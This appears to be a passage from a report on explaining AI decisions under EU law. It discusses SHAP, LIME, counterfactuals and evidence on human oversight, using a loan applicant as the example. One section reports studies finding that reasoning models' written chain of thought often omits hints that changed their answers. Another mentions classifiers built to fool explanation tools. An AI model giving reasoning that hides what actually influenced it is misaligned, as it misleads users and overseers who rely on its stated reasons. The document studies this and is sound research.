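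EU Law Radar sees a dilemma in the question about calculations. Requiring experts to explain the algorithm in full would prevent courts from using proprietary software, but without that requirement, the software's licence would determine how much experts explained. The CJEU took a middle position in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, requiring the controller to explain the principles it had actually applied but not to disclose the formula. An accident expert could similarly state the assumed speeds and braking distances and show how changing them affects the result.

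*First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) argues that neither C-806/24 nor C-245/25 can yet succeed on Article 86. The Sofia court anticipated this problem in the insurers' case and asked whether it may seek an interpretation of rules that do not yet apply. EU Law Radar still listed that case as pending in August 2026. If the CJEU answers, it may have to say when Article 86 begins to apply.

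## Can existing explanation methods supply what the law asks for?

A bank that owes Anna an explanation must first find out why its model scored her as it did. The GDPR requires the bank to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", and Article 86, once it applies, will require it to explain the main elements of the decision, but neither law specifies a technique. The bank can use a model that people can read, or run a separate program to explain one that they can't.

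### Models that people can read

A short decision tree, a points table and a logistic regression are all interpretable models. A more flexible type is the additive model:

$$f(x) = c + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

Each *f* is a curve that the developer can plot. The curve for income might rise steeply up to 2,000 euros a month and then flatten, a shape that a logistic regression with a single weight for income could not represent. To explain Anna's score, the bank reads one value off each curve and adds them up. The same income contributes the same amount for every applicant.

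A plain additive model cannot represent interactions, such as a missed payment that matters only for people with short credit histories. Developers can add a few interactions by hand, but each one makes the model harder to read. Similarly, a decision tree with 500 branches is no easier to follow than an ensemble.

### LIME: a simple model around one applicant

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, dates from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. It is a post-hoc method that works on any model, because it needs only the inputs and outputs. For Anna, the program would:

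1. create several thousand artificial applicants by randomly changing facts in her file;
2. run the scoring model on each of them;
3. give more weight to those who most resemble Anna;
4. fit a linear regression to the weighted results, usually with only a few inputs;
5. report the regression's coefficients as the explanation.

The regression is called a local surrogate because it stands in for the model near one applicant. Its result depends on how close the artificial applicants are to the real one. Suppose Anna owes 6,500 euros on her cards, and the model's estimate of her risk drops only when the debt falls below 5,000. If the artificial applicants owe between 5,500 and 7,500 euros, LIME shows that card debt has no effect. If they owe between 3,500 and 9,500, it shows a strong effect. Both results are correct for their range, and the method does not determine which range to use for Anna's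 explanation. Two runs can also give different results because the artificial applicants are random.

### SHAP: dividing a score among the inputs

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, adapts a rule from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the share of input *j* as:

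$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all inputs, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *j*. *v(S)* is the model's average output when the inputs in *S* have Anna's values and the others vary. The bracket is the change in that average when *j* also takes Anna's value. The fraction weights the groups so that every order of adding the inputs counts equally.

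The model put Anna's risk of default at 22 per cent. It put the risk at 9 per cent for a reference applicant who is identical except for having no past default and owing 2,000 euros less. Adding only the past default to the reference applicant raises the estimate to 14 per cent, adding only the extra debt raises it to 11, and adding both raises it to 22. The past default therefore contributes 5 points if it is added first and 11 if it is added second, an average of 8. The extra debt contributes 2 or 8, an average of 5. The two averages add up to 13 points, the difference between the two applicants' estimates.

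This additivity is one of SHAP's attractions. Another is that an input that never changes the output gets a share of zero, at least if the program varies the inputs independently. But the shares are easy to misread. Anna might conclude that removing the default would lower her risk by 8 points, when her risk would actually fall by 11.

### Counterfactuals: the nearest approval

To find a counterfactual explanation, a program searches for the applicant most like Anna whom the model would accept, and reports what is different:

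$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to } f(x') \text{ reaching the threshold}$$

Here *x* is Anna's file, *x'* is the altered file and *d* measures the distance between them. The developer has to choose that measure, which means deciding whether owing 2,000 euros less is a smaller change than having an account that is two years older. The developer must also exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger. Several altered files may be about equally close to Anna's, so some programs return a varied set of them.

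Unlike LIME's regression, a counterfactual does not approximate the model. If the bank reruns its model on the altered file, it gets the result it told Anna about. However, the counterfactual covers only that one file.

### Two models, one refusal

Suppose income and savings are perfectly correlated among the bank's applicants, and Anna is 3 units below average on both. Model A's score is 2 × income and model B's is 2 × savings, with income and savings measured from their averages. The bank refuses applicants who score below −5.

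| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's score | −6 (refused) | −6 (refused) |
| SHAP share of income | −6 | 0 |
| SHAP share of savings | 0 | −6 |
| Score if only her income rises by half a unit | −5 (accepted) | −6 (refused) |

The two models give the same score to everyone in the bank's data, so no accuracy test on that data can distinguish them. Yet SHAP attributes the refusal entirely to income in model A and entirely to savings in model B. If Anna is refused, earning slightly more would get her a loan under model A but would not help under model B.

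The table uses the interventional version of SHAP, which varies income and savings independently. The conditional version uses only combinations that occur in the data, so fixing Anna's savings at −3 also fixes her income at −3. The conditional version gives each input a share of −3 in both models. For model A, half the total therefore goes to savings, which the model does not use. A bank could report either version and truthfully call it SHAP. The interventional version fits the GDPR's words "actually applied" better because it assigns nothing to data the model did not use.

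Suppose the bank uses model A, tells Anna to raise her income, and retrains the model before she applies again. If retraining happens to produce model B, the bank will refuse her even though she followed correct advice.

### Why the main reason can change with retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that this problem cannot be fully solved. They define three properties for a ranking of inputs by importance. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one input above another whenever the model relies more on the first. It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training could produce, and complete if it orders every pair of inputs.

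The theorem assumes that, for any two inputs in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. No ranking of the inputs can then be faithful, stable and complete. For example, model A relies more on income and model B relies more on savings. A complete ranking must put one of these inputs ahead of the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models. But a faithful ranking must put income first for A and savings first for B. The proof takes four lines, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified the theorem.

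The conclusion depends largely on the assumption, and correlation alone does not guarantee that the assumption holds. In data on 32,581 loans from the American company Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found three pairs of correlated inputs whose order of importance stayed stable, because one input in each pair was clearly more important. Unstable order is still common. They trained 20 models on each of 77 public data sets, and in 68 per cent of the data sets at least one correlated pair changed order in more than a tenth of the models. In a lending simulation with five correlated kinds of income, the main reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models the lender used for 43.2 per cent of 6,602 refused applicants.

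The theorem does not show that SHAP misdescribes the model a bank uses. A fixed model gives Anna the same ranking every time, and the law concerns the decision that this model helped to make. Instability matters when the bank retrains the model, or when an auditor trains a copy and expects to find the same reasons. It also shows that the choice between income and savings may have depended on chance during training, and Anna might fairly object to that.

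As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training about 25 models, averaging their SHAP values and reporting ties. In the simulation, this made every applicant's main reason stable. It worked less well on Taiwanese credit card data, where two monthly bill amounts still changed order 16 per cent of the time. For models A and B, the average share would be −3 for each input, which is true of neither model. The average describes what the bank's training method tends to produce, so it belongs in the technical documentation, but it would be a poor answer to a borrower who asks why a particular model rejected her application.

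The bank could also drop one of the redundant inputs, such as savings, so that training could no longer switch between the two. But the predictions may change, and the bank loses some information if the two inputs aren't perfectly correlated.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc methods may work in cooperative settings but are pointless or even harmful in adversarial ones. In their terms, a software engineer who uses SHAP to find a fault is in a cooperative setting, because the engineer wants the most revealing explanation. The setting is adversarial when a bank expects a complaint, since the bank may prefer the explanation that is hardest to challenge.

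One paper argues that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, only a mathematical function that different methods summarise differently. It compared four methods on the same person and the same model, an ensemble of decision trees trained on census data about income. SHAP showed a strong contribution from the first input, while a counterfactual method ranked the ninth input highest, even though both methods were working correctly.

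A bank can therefore influence an explanation without lying. It can choose the explanation method and its settings, the exact form of the model and, for SHAP, the reference group to which the applicant is compared. Suppose a model adds income and length of credit history, and Anna is 3 units below the average applicant on each. If the reference group is all applicants, SHAP assigns −3 to each input. Applicants under 30 are on average 1 unit below the overall mean for income and 3 units below for credit history. If they are the reference group, SHAP assigns −2 to Anna's income and zero to her credit history. The bank could use this younger group to hide that the credit history input works against young people.

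Developers can also deliberately make explanations misleading. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated on real people's data but not on the artificial data that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations did not reveal the discrimination. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc methods are structurally unable to certify that a model's reasoning treats groups fairly.

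Bordt and colleagues doubt that testing the explanations would help. An examiner who sees only decisions and explanations can check little more than whether they are consistent with each other. An examiner with access to the model would do better to test its decisions directly. If society is unwilling to give the bank any discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no alternative to banning black-box models for that use and requiring interpretable or otherwise constrained models.

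The argument is strongest for the explanation the bank sends to Anna. It is weaker for Article 13, because the software company and the bank both benefit when officers read scores correctly. Bordt and colleagues do not draw this distinction because they treat developer and user as one party. Regulators could also reduce the bank's freedom by fixing the method, the settings and the reference group in advance, for example in a technical standard. The bank would still control the shape of the model, but it could no longer choose a new reference group for each complaint.

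### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to turn the Act into a way of choosing between methods. They selected ten widely used ones and rated each from 1 to 5 on seven criteria in three categories:

- faithfulness: whether the explanation includes only inputs that mattered, leaves out only inputs that did not, and covers the model's full rationale;
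- robustness: whether it stays similar after small changes to the input, and whether it resists manipulation;
- complexity: whether it is short, and how much detail it gives.

They then decided which criteria each provision of the Act requires. They read Article 86 as requiring short explanations of individual decisions, and Article 11 as requiring detailed documentation of the whole model. Methods that could not produce the right kind of explanation at the right time dropped out. The score of method *a* under provision *r* is:

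$$S(a,r) = \frac{1}{|R_r|}\sum_{p \in R_r} \frac{\sum_{s} \lambda_s \,\mathrm{Score}(a,s)}{\sum_{s} \lambda_s}$$

The inner fraction converts the ratings within a required category *p* to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them. The weight λ is 1 for a mandatory criterion, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one. The outer sum averages the categories.

SHAP ranked first throughout, scoring 0.80 for Article 86, 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14, and 0.76 for Article 11 and Annex IV. Its Article 86 score is the average of 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for brevity. Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, ranked second for Article 86 with 0.68. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build rules, is third in the published ranking with 0.67, but the counterfactual program DiCE has the same score when calculated from the published ratings. LIME scored 0.40.

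Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 0.80 does not mean 80 per cent compliance. They had ChatGPT draft the ratings, then revised every one after reviewing the literature. The rankings held when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this did not test the ratings, which are more doubtful than the weights. SHAP's full score for faithfulness is hard to accept, because one version of SHAP attributes model A's refusal to savings. Its high rating for stability does not contradict the theorem, because Sovrano and colleagues mean stability for one fixed model. They also left out interpretable models, so the exercise can't show whether a bank should use any of these methods.

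### Explanations that state their own limits

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial solution in which providers attach a card to each explanation, stating in plain language which conclusions a reader can draw from it.

In their example, a bank tells a 32-year-old applicant with 4,000 dollars in her account that she needs 14,000 to be approved. She plans to save 5,000 a year and reapply in two years. She assumes that 15,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. With a complicated model, either assumption can be false even though the counterfactual is correct. Günther and colleagues proved that a counterfactual provides no reliable information about a model's wider behaviour if it fails as soon as the applicant's details change slightly.

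The card gives the range within which the advice remains valid. One example, for a decision tree trained on old German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks, and adds that this works only as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. A bank might be embarrassed to send that condition, but the applicant needs to know it, and it might lead the bank's own staff to ask why the model behaves so oddly.

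SHAP needs more technical cards. In one example, a doctor sees that older patients have higher SHAP values for age and infers that the model would give a patient a higher risk if that patient were older. For one patient the model would instead give a lower risk, because the shares of other inputs also change with age. The card plots how far the prediction can move when only age changes, and a wide band means the doctor should not draw that inference. This problem does not arise in an additive model, because each input's SHAP value is its own curve, measured from the average.

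Günther and colleagues suggest that providers could use the cards to meet Article 13, and that deployers could build Article 86 explanations from them. They have not yet tested the cards on users. A bank could still choose a flattering counterfactual, but a stated range is easier to disprove than an explanation without one, because a single refused applicant whose file falls within the range would show that the card is wrong.

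### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against relying on post-hoc explanations, because an explanation that matched its model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the person affected cannot tell whether theirs is wrong. This objection applies most strongly to surrogates such as LIME, and less to counterfactuals, which can be exactly right about the one change they describe.

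Rudin also rejects the assumption that interpretable models are less accurate. In her best-known example, a list of three rules predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, using only age, sex and the number of earlier offences. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. She adds that developers who can read a model are more likely to notice and correct faults in the data, which can make the final model more accurate. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, sellers of black boxes would have to report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task.

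The evidence on accuracy depends on which models researchers compare. Lessmann and colleagues tested 41 methods on eight data sets in *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (2015), and several ensembles predicted defaults better than logistic regression. That supports the software company's choice of an ensemble, but logistic regression is among the simplest alternatives. Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

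For credit scoring, the software company should have to show that an additive model would do noticeably worse on its own data. But simple models perform far worse at identifying faces or reading free text, where the raw inputs are pixels or words that mean little one at a time. Annex III covers both kinds of system, so a general ban on black boxes would reduce performance much more in some areas than in others.

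Interpretability does not make a model's choices less arbitrary. Models A and B are both as interpretable as a model can be, so the bank could tell Anna exactly which input counted, but it would still have no good reason for using income rather than savings.

### Can a language model explain itself?

An employer could ask a language model to assess job applications and write down its reasons, without needing LIME or SHAP. The text would read like a human explanation, but it is also model output and may not reflect what produced the assessment.

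Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. At these rates, if an applicant's surname had changed a model's answer, most of the explanations would have omitted it.

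In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues tested models on ordinary questions without hints. They asked whether one thing was larger than another, then reversed the question. Models gave the same answer both times, with a plausible argument for each, at rates from 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Such contradictions were rare in the better models, but the same Claude model usually failed to mention the hints, so a model's reasoning can be consistent and still omit what influenced its answer.

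Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Measuring which words mattered to a language model is not a reliable alternative. In 2026 Caraker and colleagues trained a small language model five times to classify film reviews and measured how much attention it paid to each word. For 14.5 per cent of neighbouring word pairs, the order of importance was unstable across training runs. They consider this result only suggestive because their theorem does not cover attention.

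### Which method serves which duty

| Method | Can serve | Cannot serve |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | Article 13, the technical documentation, and individual explanations under the GDPR and Article 86 | Uses where only complex models are accurate enough, such as face recognition |
| LIME | A developer's own search for faults | Individual explanations, unless the result holds across ranges and repeated runs |
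| SHAP | The technical documentation, and showing trained officers which inputs affected a score | Telling applicants what to change; certifying that a model does not discriminate |
| Counterfactuals | Telling applicants what would have changed the result, as the Court of Justice suggested | Describing how the whole model works |
| SHAP averaged over retrained models | Documenting which rankings of inputs are unreliable | Explaining a decision by the model in use |
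| A language model's written reasoning | Giving a human reviewer points to check | Proving which procedure the model actually applied |

If Anna's bank keeps its ensemble, it could meet most of its duty to her by giving her a copy of the data it used and several counterfactuals, each with a stated range. One counterfactual should show the change that lowers her risk most, even if another change looks better for the bank. She needs the data because every method in the table takes the inputs as given, including the stranger's default.

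Counterfactuals are also the easiest explanations for an authority to check. An authority with access to the model can remove the default, rerun the model and see whether the estimate falls to 11 per cent.

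## Do explanations help people catch a system's errors?

Unlike an authority, the loan officer cannot rerun the model to test an explanation and must decide on Anna's application from what the screen shows. The AI Act still relies on people like the officer to catch a system's mistakes before they harm anyone.

### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act's rules on human oversight, published online by the European Commission as *Article 14*, require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The Omnibus postponed the article along with the other high-risk requirements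 but did not change its wording.

The provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of available tools;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
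- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of automation bias. An officer may fail to act because the system gave no warning, or may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Article 14 requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of this tendency, and the provider does not have to show that awareness reduces it.

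A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Recital 73 justifies the rule by citing the serious consequences of a wrong match. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, although a wrong match in those areas can lead to someone being detained.

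A second checker helps most when the two checkers make different mistakes. If each accepts 30 of every 100 false matches, and their mistakes are independent, only 9 will get past both. If both trust the machine, the number stays close to 30. Green reports that police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

### The assumption behind the article

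Article 14 assumes that a person who understands an output can tell when to reject it. If so, explanations should lead people to accept more of a system's correct advice and less of its wrong advice. Overall accuracy cannot show whether both happen. In this invented example, officers review 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
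| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden, out of 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 70 | 78 |

When the officers see reasons, they make more correct decisions but catch fewer of the system's errors, because they are more willing to agree with a system that is usually right. A bank might welcome that result, but the 14 people for whom the officers accepted a wrong recommendation would have no reason to welcome it.

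### Seeing how a model works

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the assumption in four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and its weights were either shown or hidden. Everyone saw the same predictions, so only the presentation could explain any difference in behaviour.

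In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed their model no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box followed theirs, even though following it would have made them more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the estimate less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

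This result is a problem for the argument that high-stakes decisions need interpretable models, because a linear regression with two inputs is about as readable as a model can be. The weights did help the researchers, who used them to predict which apartments the model would get wrong. A developer looking for faults and an officer working through a queue of cases may benefit from different things.

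### Explanations and wrong advice

Many earlier studies found that explanations improved people's decisions, but in those studies the AI alone usually did better than the person and the AI together, so people could improve just by agreeing with it more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The study recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. One group worked alone, one saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence, and others also saw explanations.

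In the beer review task, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence did better than both, at 89 per cent. Also highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI brought no further gain, with accuracy at 88 per cent. The other two tasks showed no significant benefit from explanations either.

For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the average did not show. For book reviews, the explanations instead helped people resist wrong advice. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on that task and learned to rely on it less.

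Researchers also tried showing people the case for the AI's second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its doubtful recommendations less often, but their final answers were not significantly better. Someone who doubts a recommendation still has to find the right answer. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve accuracy either, so the problem was not simply poor explanations.

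### When people and AI work together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

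Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One experiment used the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 90. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 69. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

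This is a serious difficulty for human oversight. Organisations often buy a system because it predicts better than their staff, so the overseer has to find errors in predictions that are usually more accurate than their own.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a later meta-analysis by the same researchers, covers generative AI. AI agents carry it out and update it, and by October 2026 it contained 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

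This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This is the best recent evidence in their favour, but it comes from an exploratory comparison between studies that also differed in other ways. It also does not show that people caught more errors, because accuracy can rise while people catch fewer, as it did with the officers in the invented example above.

### Newer systems

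Generative AI can produce fluent reasons for almost any recommendation. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered questions before and after reading a language model's analysis. Their accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent, but all but one of the models led an appreciable number of people to abandon a correct answer. Some of these people had fixed on a single detail that the analysis emphasised or a bad outcome that it described vividly.

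Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from each source. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether its advice was correct. People nevertheless followed the advice more when the conclusions agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change people's decisions.

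Written explanations improved accuracy in the same experiment, again because people followed the AI more often, which raises average accuracy when the AI is right three times out of four. Mishra and colleagues found no improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

Explaining a system's uncertainty may help people catch its errors more than explaining why it reached its verdict. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, compares the two and cites earlier work in which information about uncertainty reduced overreliance. It also describes the research on explanations and reliance as conflicting. Participants found explanations particularly helpful when the AI was correct or very confident, but an overseer needs the most help when it is wrong.

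### The Commission's own experiment

The closest test of Anna's situation comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) examines whether professionals correct an AI that discriminates.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. They measured performance at work by having the participants add up numbers for five minutes. They measured reliability as borrowers by lending each participant a sum that tripled in value and letting them choose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict these results. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy in the lending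 task from 91.7 to 84.5 per cent.

Next, 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair model and 477 had a generic one. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers warned those using a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals also saw LIME explanations, converted into a grade for each characteristic. In one example, the screen showed two plus signs next to "Male" for one applicant and two minus signs next to "Female" for the other, so even someone without technical training could see that gender counted against the woman in the AI's assessment.

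The professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the fair AI this difference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women instead. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality, because the professionals' own preferences still influenced their choices.

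The professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. They overrode it partly to suit their own preferences, and their decisions still passed on its bias. A high rate of overrides is therefore poor evidence that oversight works.

Every professional who had an AI saw the grades, so the experiment cannot show what the explanations added. It does show that a visible reason and an explicit warning were not enough. Adding up numbers is also a crude substitute for a job, and little money was at stake. But the participants hire or lend for a living, and 44 per cent had more than five years' experience.

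In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said their role was to represent their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), concludes that the study overturns the assumption that human oversight automatically counteracts AI bias.

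HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a similar result from the University of Washington. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. Four of the five were equally qualified, but participants' choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

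Green had already concluded that people cannot do what oversight rules expect of them. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

He argues that such rules can cause harm as well as fail. A government that could not defend an algorithm on its own merits can adopt it by promising that a person will make the final decision. This promise makes the system look safe without fixing its errors. Officials can then blame that person when the algorithm fails, while still praising the algorithm when it works.

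Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators had done their job badly, but they had not chosen the system. Anna's bank could similarly advertise its model's accuracy and then, when she complained, tell her that the loan officer should have noticed the mistake.

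Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, rather than removing people and letting algorithms decide alone. An agency could not use an algorithm without first justifying in writing why it suits the decision and providing evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency would also have to publish this justification and wait for the public to review and approve it.

Green's criticism fits the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions better than it fits the AI Act, because the Act also regulates data, accuracy and documentation, and aims oversight mainly at the risks that remain after those requirements are met. Anna's bank must describe its oversight measures in its fundamental rights impact assessment, which resembles the first stage of Green's proposal. But the bank does not have to show that the measures work, and nobody has to approve the assessment. Public approval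 would be an odd requirement for a private lender's software, and approval by the financial supervisor would be a closer equivalent.

### Can better oversight solve the problem?

Supporters of human oversight can reply that most of these experiments gave people little preparation and a poor interface. However, the evidence on training is discouraging. Green cites research in which training reduced some forms of automation bias without eliminating them, and the bias persisted even after people were explicitly told to verify the system's output. The Joint Research Centre's warning did not work either. Specific instructions about what to check, which the professionals asked for, might help more than a general warning, but the experiment did not test this.

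The evidence is better for having people decide before they see the system's output. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 new participants estimate every price before they learned that a model existed. Seeing the model's weights no longer made people worse at correcting its mistakes. Mishra and colleagues note that other researchers have found that such prompts reduce overreliance but require more effort. An employer who bought the system to save time may not accept the extra effort.

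A fourth experiment, with 800 people, added a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People then moved further from the model's inflated estimates, and those who saw its weights performed about as well as those who did not. Such a message is easy to add, but it works only for cases that a program can recognise as unusual.

People need the authority to override a system, but having it doesn't ensure that they will use it well. Everyone in these experiments was free to reject the advice. American judges are too, and in several places they have often detained defendants whom an algorithm recommended for release. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In contrast, an evaluation of a child welfare system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff had overridden many of the algorithm's errors.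 The Joint Research Centre's interviews suggest that employees may not use their authority if they expect trouble for doing so. None of these experiments varied how much time people had, so they don't show how much a lighter workload would help.

The remaining option is to test the oversight itself before relying on it. No study described here compares organisations that run such tests with organisations that don't. The case for testing is that researchers have predicted the results poorly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wrongly expected people to follow a simple, visible model more closely, and Bansal and colleagues wrongly expected explanations that adapt to the AI's confidence to improve decisions.

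A bank could test this by giving 60 officers the same 40 past applications, with known mistakes in 10 of the scores. A third would see the score alone, a third would also see reasons, and a third would record their own view first. The bank would count how often each group accepted correct scores and how often it caught wrong ones. It would also need to monitor real outcomes afterwards, because officers may behave differently when they know they are being tested. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends this kind of monitoring, as well as giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Article 14 does not prescribe such a test, but the draft standard on human oversight could require one.

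### What the loan officer could catch

Suppose the software company adds a panel to the officer's screen showing that the recorded default raised Anna's score more than any other factor. The officer checks the credit register and finds the false entry there. The explanation is accurate and matches the register, so the refusal looks better founded than it did without the panel. Deciding before seeing the score would not help much, because the officer would see the same false entry in the file.

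The panel could help if the bank required officers to ask applicants about any single entry that makes the difference between approval and refusal. The default is such an entry, because without it the model's estimate would be below the bank's limit. The officer would therefore ask Anna about it even without suspecting an error. She would recognise the mistake, and the bank could investigate before refusing her.

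The postcode problem needs a different safeguard. The panel could show that Anna's district counted against her, but professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study saw that gender counted against applicants and still let it influence their choices. Even an officer who objected could correct only their own files, so the software company would have to change the model.

If the data are correct but the model's estimate for Anna is wrong, the officer may have no good way to tell. An officer who predicts defaults less accurately than the model will probably make decisions worse, on average, by adjusting its estimates on instinct. In the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when they divided the work, although that comparison was also exploratory. For a lender, this could mean leaving the estimate to the model and having officers check the facts behind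 it and ask about things the file does not contain, such as a new job that starts next month.

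## Should AI have to explain itself when people often cannot?

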